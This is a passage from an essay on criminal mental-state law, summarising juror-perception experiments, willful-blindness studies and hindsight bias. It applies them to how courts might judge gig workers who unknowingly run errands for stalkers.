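*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) was the first large test. It reported five experiments using 150 short stories. In one set, described in ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds*, a man drops wooden planks onto a bike trail. In one version he wants to injure noisy cyclists, and in another a sudden gust makes him lose his grip. Participants chose punishments with and without the Model Penal Code's definitions, and in one experiment sorted the stories by mental state. They reliably distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but could not reliably distinguish knowing from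 reckless conduct.

That experiment was about results, such as an injury, but an errand worker's guilt usually depends on a circumstance, such as who the client is. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which Simons co-authored, reports six experiments on circumstances. The participants were American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks for strangers. Each participant read nine stories, each about a different offence, including receiving stolen goods and selling alcohol to a minor.

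In the drug story, John often visits relatives in a Mexican border town, including an uncle who associates with drug dealers. In the most incriminating version, John looks inside a duffel bag of drugs and puts it in his car. In the next, the uncle pays him $100 to take the bag across the border and says with a wink that it is "just coffee", while John's sister says she doubts it is a birthday present. In the third, the uncle hands him a gift-wrapped package and calls it a present for a friend. In the last, the uncle hides cocaine in the car while John is asleep.

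In the first experiment, participants had the Code's definitions in front of them and chose the one that best described John. The table shows their choices across all nine offences.

| Version of the story | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John clearly knows | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Strong grounds for suspicion | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Weak grounds for suspicion | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
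| John took precautions | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

Participants did well on the extreme cases. But given the same strong grounds for suspicion, they divided fairly evenly among three levels of fault, only one of which would justify a conviction under a statute that requires knowledge. A fifth thought John was negligent even when he had taken precautions.

Ginther and colleagues then removed most of the doubt by stating what John thought. In the reckless version, for example, he "thinks there is a good chance" that the bag contains drugs. When the statute mentioned no mental state, 82% of participants convicted him. The researchers next gave participants a statute that required knowledge, with "knowingly" in bold and defined below, and 81% convicted him.

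In the last experiment, participants also classified John's mental state after giving their verdict. A third said that the reckless John knew, compared with 18% of those who had classified him without hearing that the law required knowledge. Ginther and colleagues suspect that people unconsciously reclassify suspicion as knowledge when a conviction depends on it. That can't be the whole explanation if about 81% again convicted him, because nearly half the participants must then have found John guilty while saying that he lacked the mental state the statute required.

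Real jurors might do better than the participants, who did not deliberate, heard no defence lawyer, and were not told to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A juror might reasonably regard "a good chance" as a high probability, which the Model Penal Code counts as knowledge, although the definition given to participants did not say so. Still, the results suggest that a jury might convict a worker for taking the risk when they thought there was a 20% chance that the client was a stalker, even though in law that worker is not guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

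Willful blindness was not one of the choices, but Ginther and colleagues mention early results from further work in which most participants saw it as a natural description of such conduct. That is only mildly reassuring, because people may readily choose the label without checking whether the defendant avoided anything.

### How people judge those who avoid finding out

In *Why blame the ostrich?*, Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023) ran two experiments modelled on *Jewell*, the case of the driver with marijuana hidden in his car. Participants thought that a willfully ignorant defendant knew more about the crime than one who suspected nothing. They also thought worse of his character. When they imagined each defendant dividing money with someone else, they expected the willfully ignorant one to steal and the unsuspecting one to share fairly.

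*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews several studies in which people blamed the willfully ignorant more than those who were ignorant by accident, but less than those who knew. Ordinary opinion therefore doesn't support the equal-culpability thesis in its broad form, though it doesn't refute it either, since most people could be wrong.

The review also helps explain why motive matters. In one experiment, a chief executive launched a product without knowing it was harmful. If the ignorance was deliberate, participants thought it more likely that the executive would have launched the product even knowing of the harm. Simons's argument relies on the same inference. Whether the ignorance was deliberate mattered less when the researchers stated what the executive would have done. In another study, people assigned less blame when information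 was costly to obtain, and held others less responsible if they had shown that they wanted to know. Such people might have some sympathy for the reluctant worker.

The conviction rates in *Decoding Guilty Minds* are compatible with this. Jurors can only find a defendant guilty or not guilty, so a juror who thinks the reluctant worker deserves a milder punishment than the knowing worker may still convict both. A separate offence with a lower sentence would let that juror convict the reluctant worker without pretending that the worker knew.

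### Judging an errand after the crime

Every story in *Decoding Guilty Minds* ended with the discovery that the incriminating fact was true. In the border stories, for example, officers always found the cocaine. Ginther and colleagues warn that this may have produced hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. They propose repeating the test without telling participants how the story ends.

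In a 1995 experiment by the legal researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should protect a riverside property from flooding. Three-quarters of those asked to judge before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the decision not to take those precautions had been negligent.

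People also attribute more intention to those whose conduct turns out badly. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which a chief executive cares only about profit and knows that a new programme will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but fewer than a quarter said he had helped intentionally when it helped. Neither experiment varied how serious the harm was, so neither shows whether jurors would be more biased if the stalker had killed the target than if he had only followed her.

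Some invented figures show how large the mistake could be. Suppose a platform has 1,000 listings for watching a building, and stalkers posted ten of them. Eight of those ten tell the worker to stay out of sight, as do 20 of the other 990. The instruction is about 40 times as common in stalkers' listings as in innocent ones, yet only eight of the 28 listings that contain it, or 29%, come from stalkers. A worker who understood these odds would have good reason to worry but would not think stalking highly probable. A jury that has seen the stalker's map of the target's day might struggle to believe that anyone could read the listing and think the client was probably innocent.

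Fragmentation can also lead a jury to acquit a guilty worker if the plan stays hidden, though it hurts an innocent one if the plan comes to light. If the police never trace the deployer, the jury may see only one listing, one photograph and a payment of $10. The defence can point out that people photograph buildings for many reasons. A worker who guessed the purpose looks the same as one who didn't, and the jury may well acquit both.

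Prosecutors must prove the stalking to convict a worker as an accessory, so they cannot always avoid showing the jury the whole plan. A judge could at least have them present the listing and messages first, as the worker saw them, and the other errands later. Jurors would still know from the fact of a trial that something had gone wrong, but they could form a first impression of the errand before learning its purpose.

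### Evidence from before the crime

Messages are the best evidence, because the worker wrote or read them before anyone knew the outcome. In *United States v. Goffer* (2013), a case about illegal share tips that Simons discusses, Goffer told a recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the tips came from, so that he could truthfully tell the government he didn't know. Another trader, Kimelman, joined in, joking that the source was a man fixing a pothole. The appeals court held that the jury could consider whether Kimelman had deliberately avoided the truth. The calculating worker's remark to a friend is the same kind of evidence, but the reluctant worker may have left no such message.

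High pay is useful evidence when it is far above what the same worker usually earns for similar work. Someone who normally gets $15 for an hour of watching should wonder why a client is offering $300. Ordinary pay is much weaker evidence, since the typical abusive listing on RentAHuman offered less than the site's typical listing.

Requests for secrecy vary in the same way. A client planning a surprise party may ask a worker to stay out of sight, and a family may want its troubles kept private. An instruction to delete the messages, or to give the police a false name, is harder to explain innocently, and the worker can infer from it that the client expects the police to take an interest.

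A worker's failure to ask questions is the hardest evidence to interpret. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), which Simons cites, a man was paid to smuggle money from the United States to Mexico. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he had no need to know where the money came from, so not asking did not make him deliberately ignorant of a drug operation. Most errand workers have even less need to know the client's reasons. Asking a question is better evidence than not asking, though a calculating worker might ask one for show. The worker's response to an evasive answer would be stronger evidence, especially if the worker had time to withdraw.

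A platform may also have a record of how other people reacted to the same listing. If 40 people applied without comment, a jury would have reason to doubt that the purpose was obvious. If six of them asked who lived in the building, and another refused the job as Jewell's friend did, the listing looked suspicious at the time. These reactions cannot prove what the worker thought, but they came before anybody was hurt, so hindsight did not affect them.
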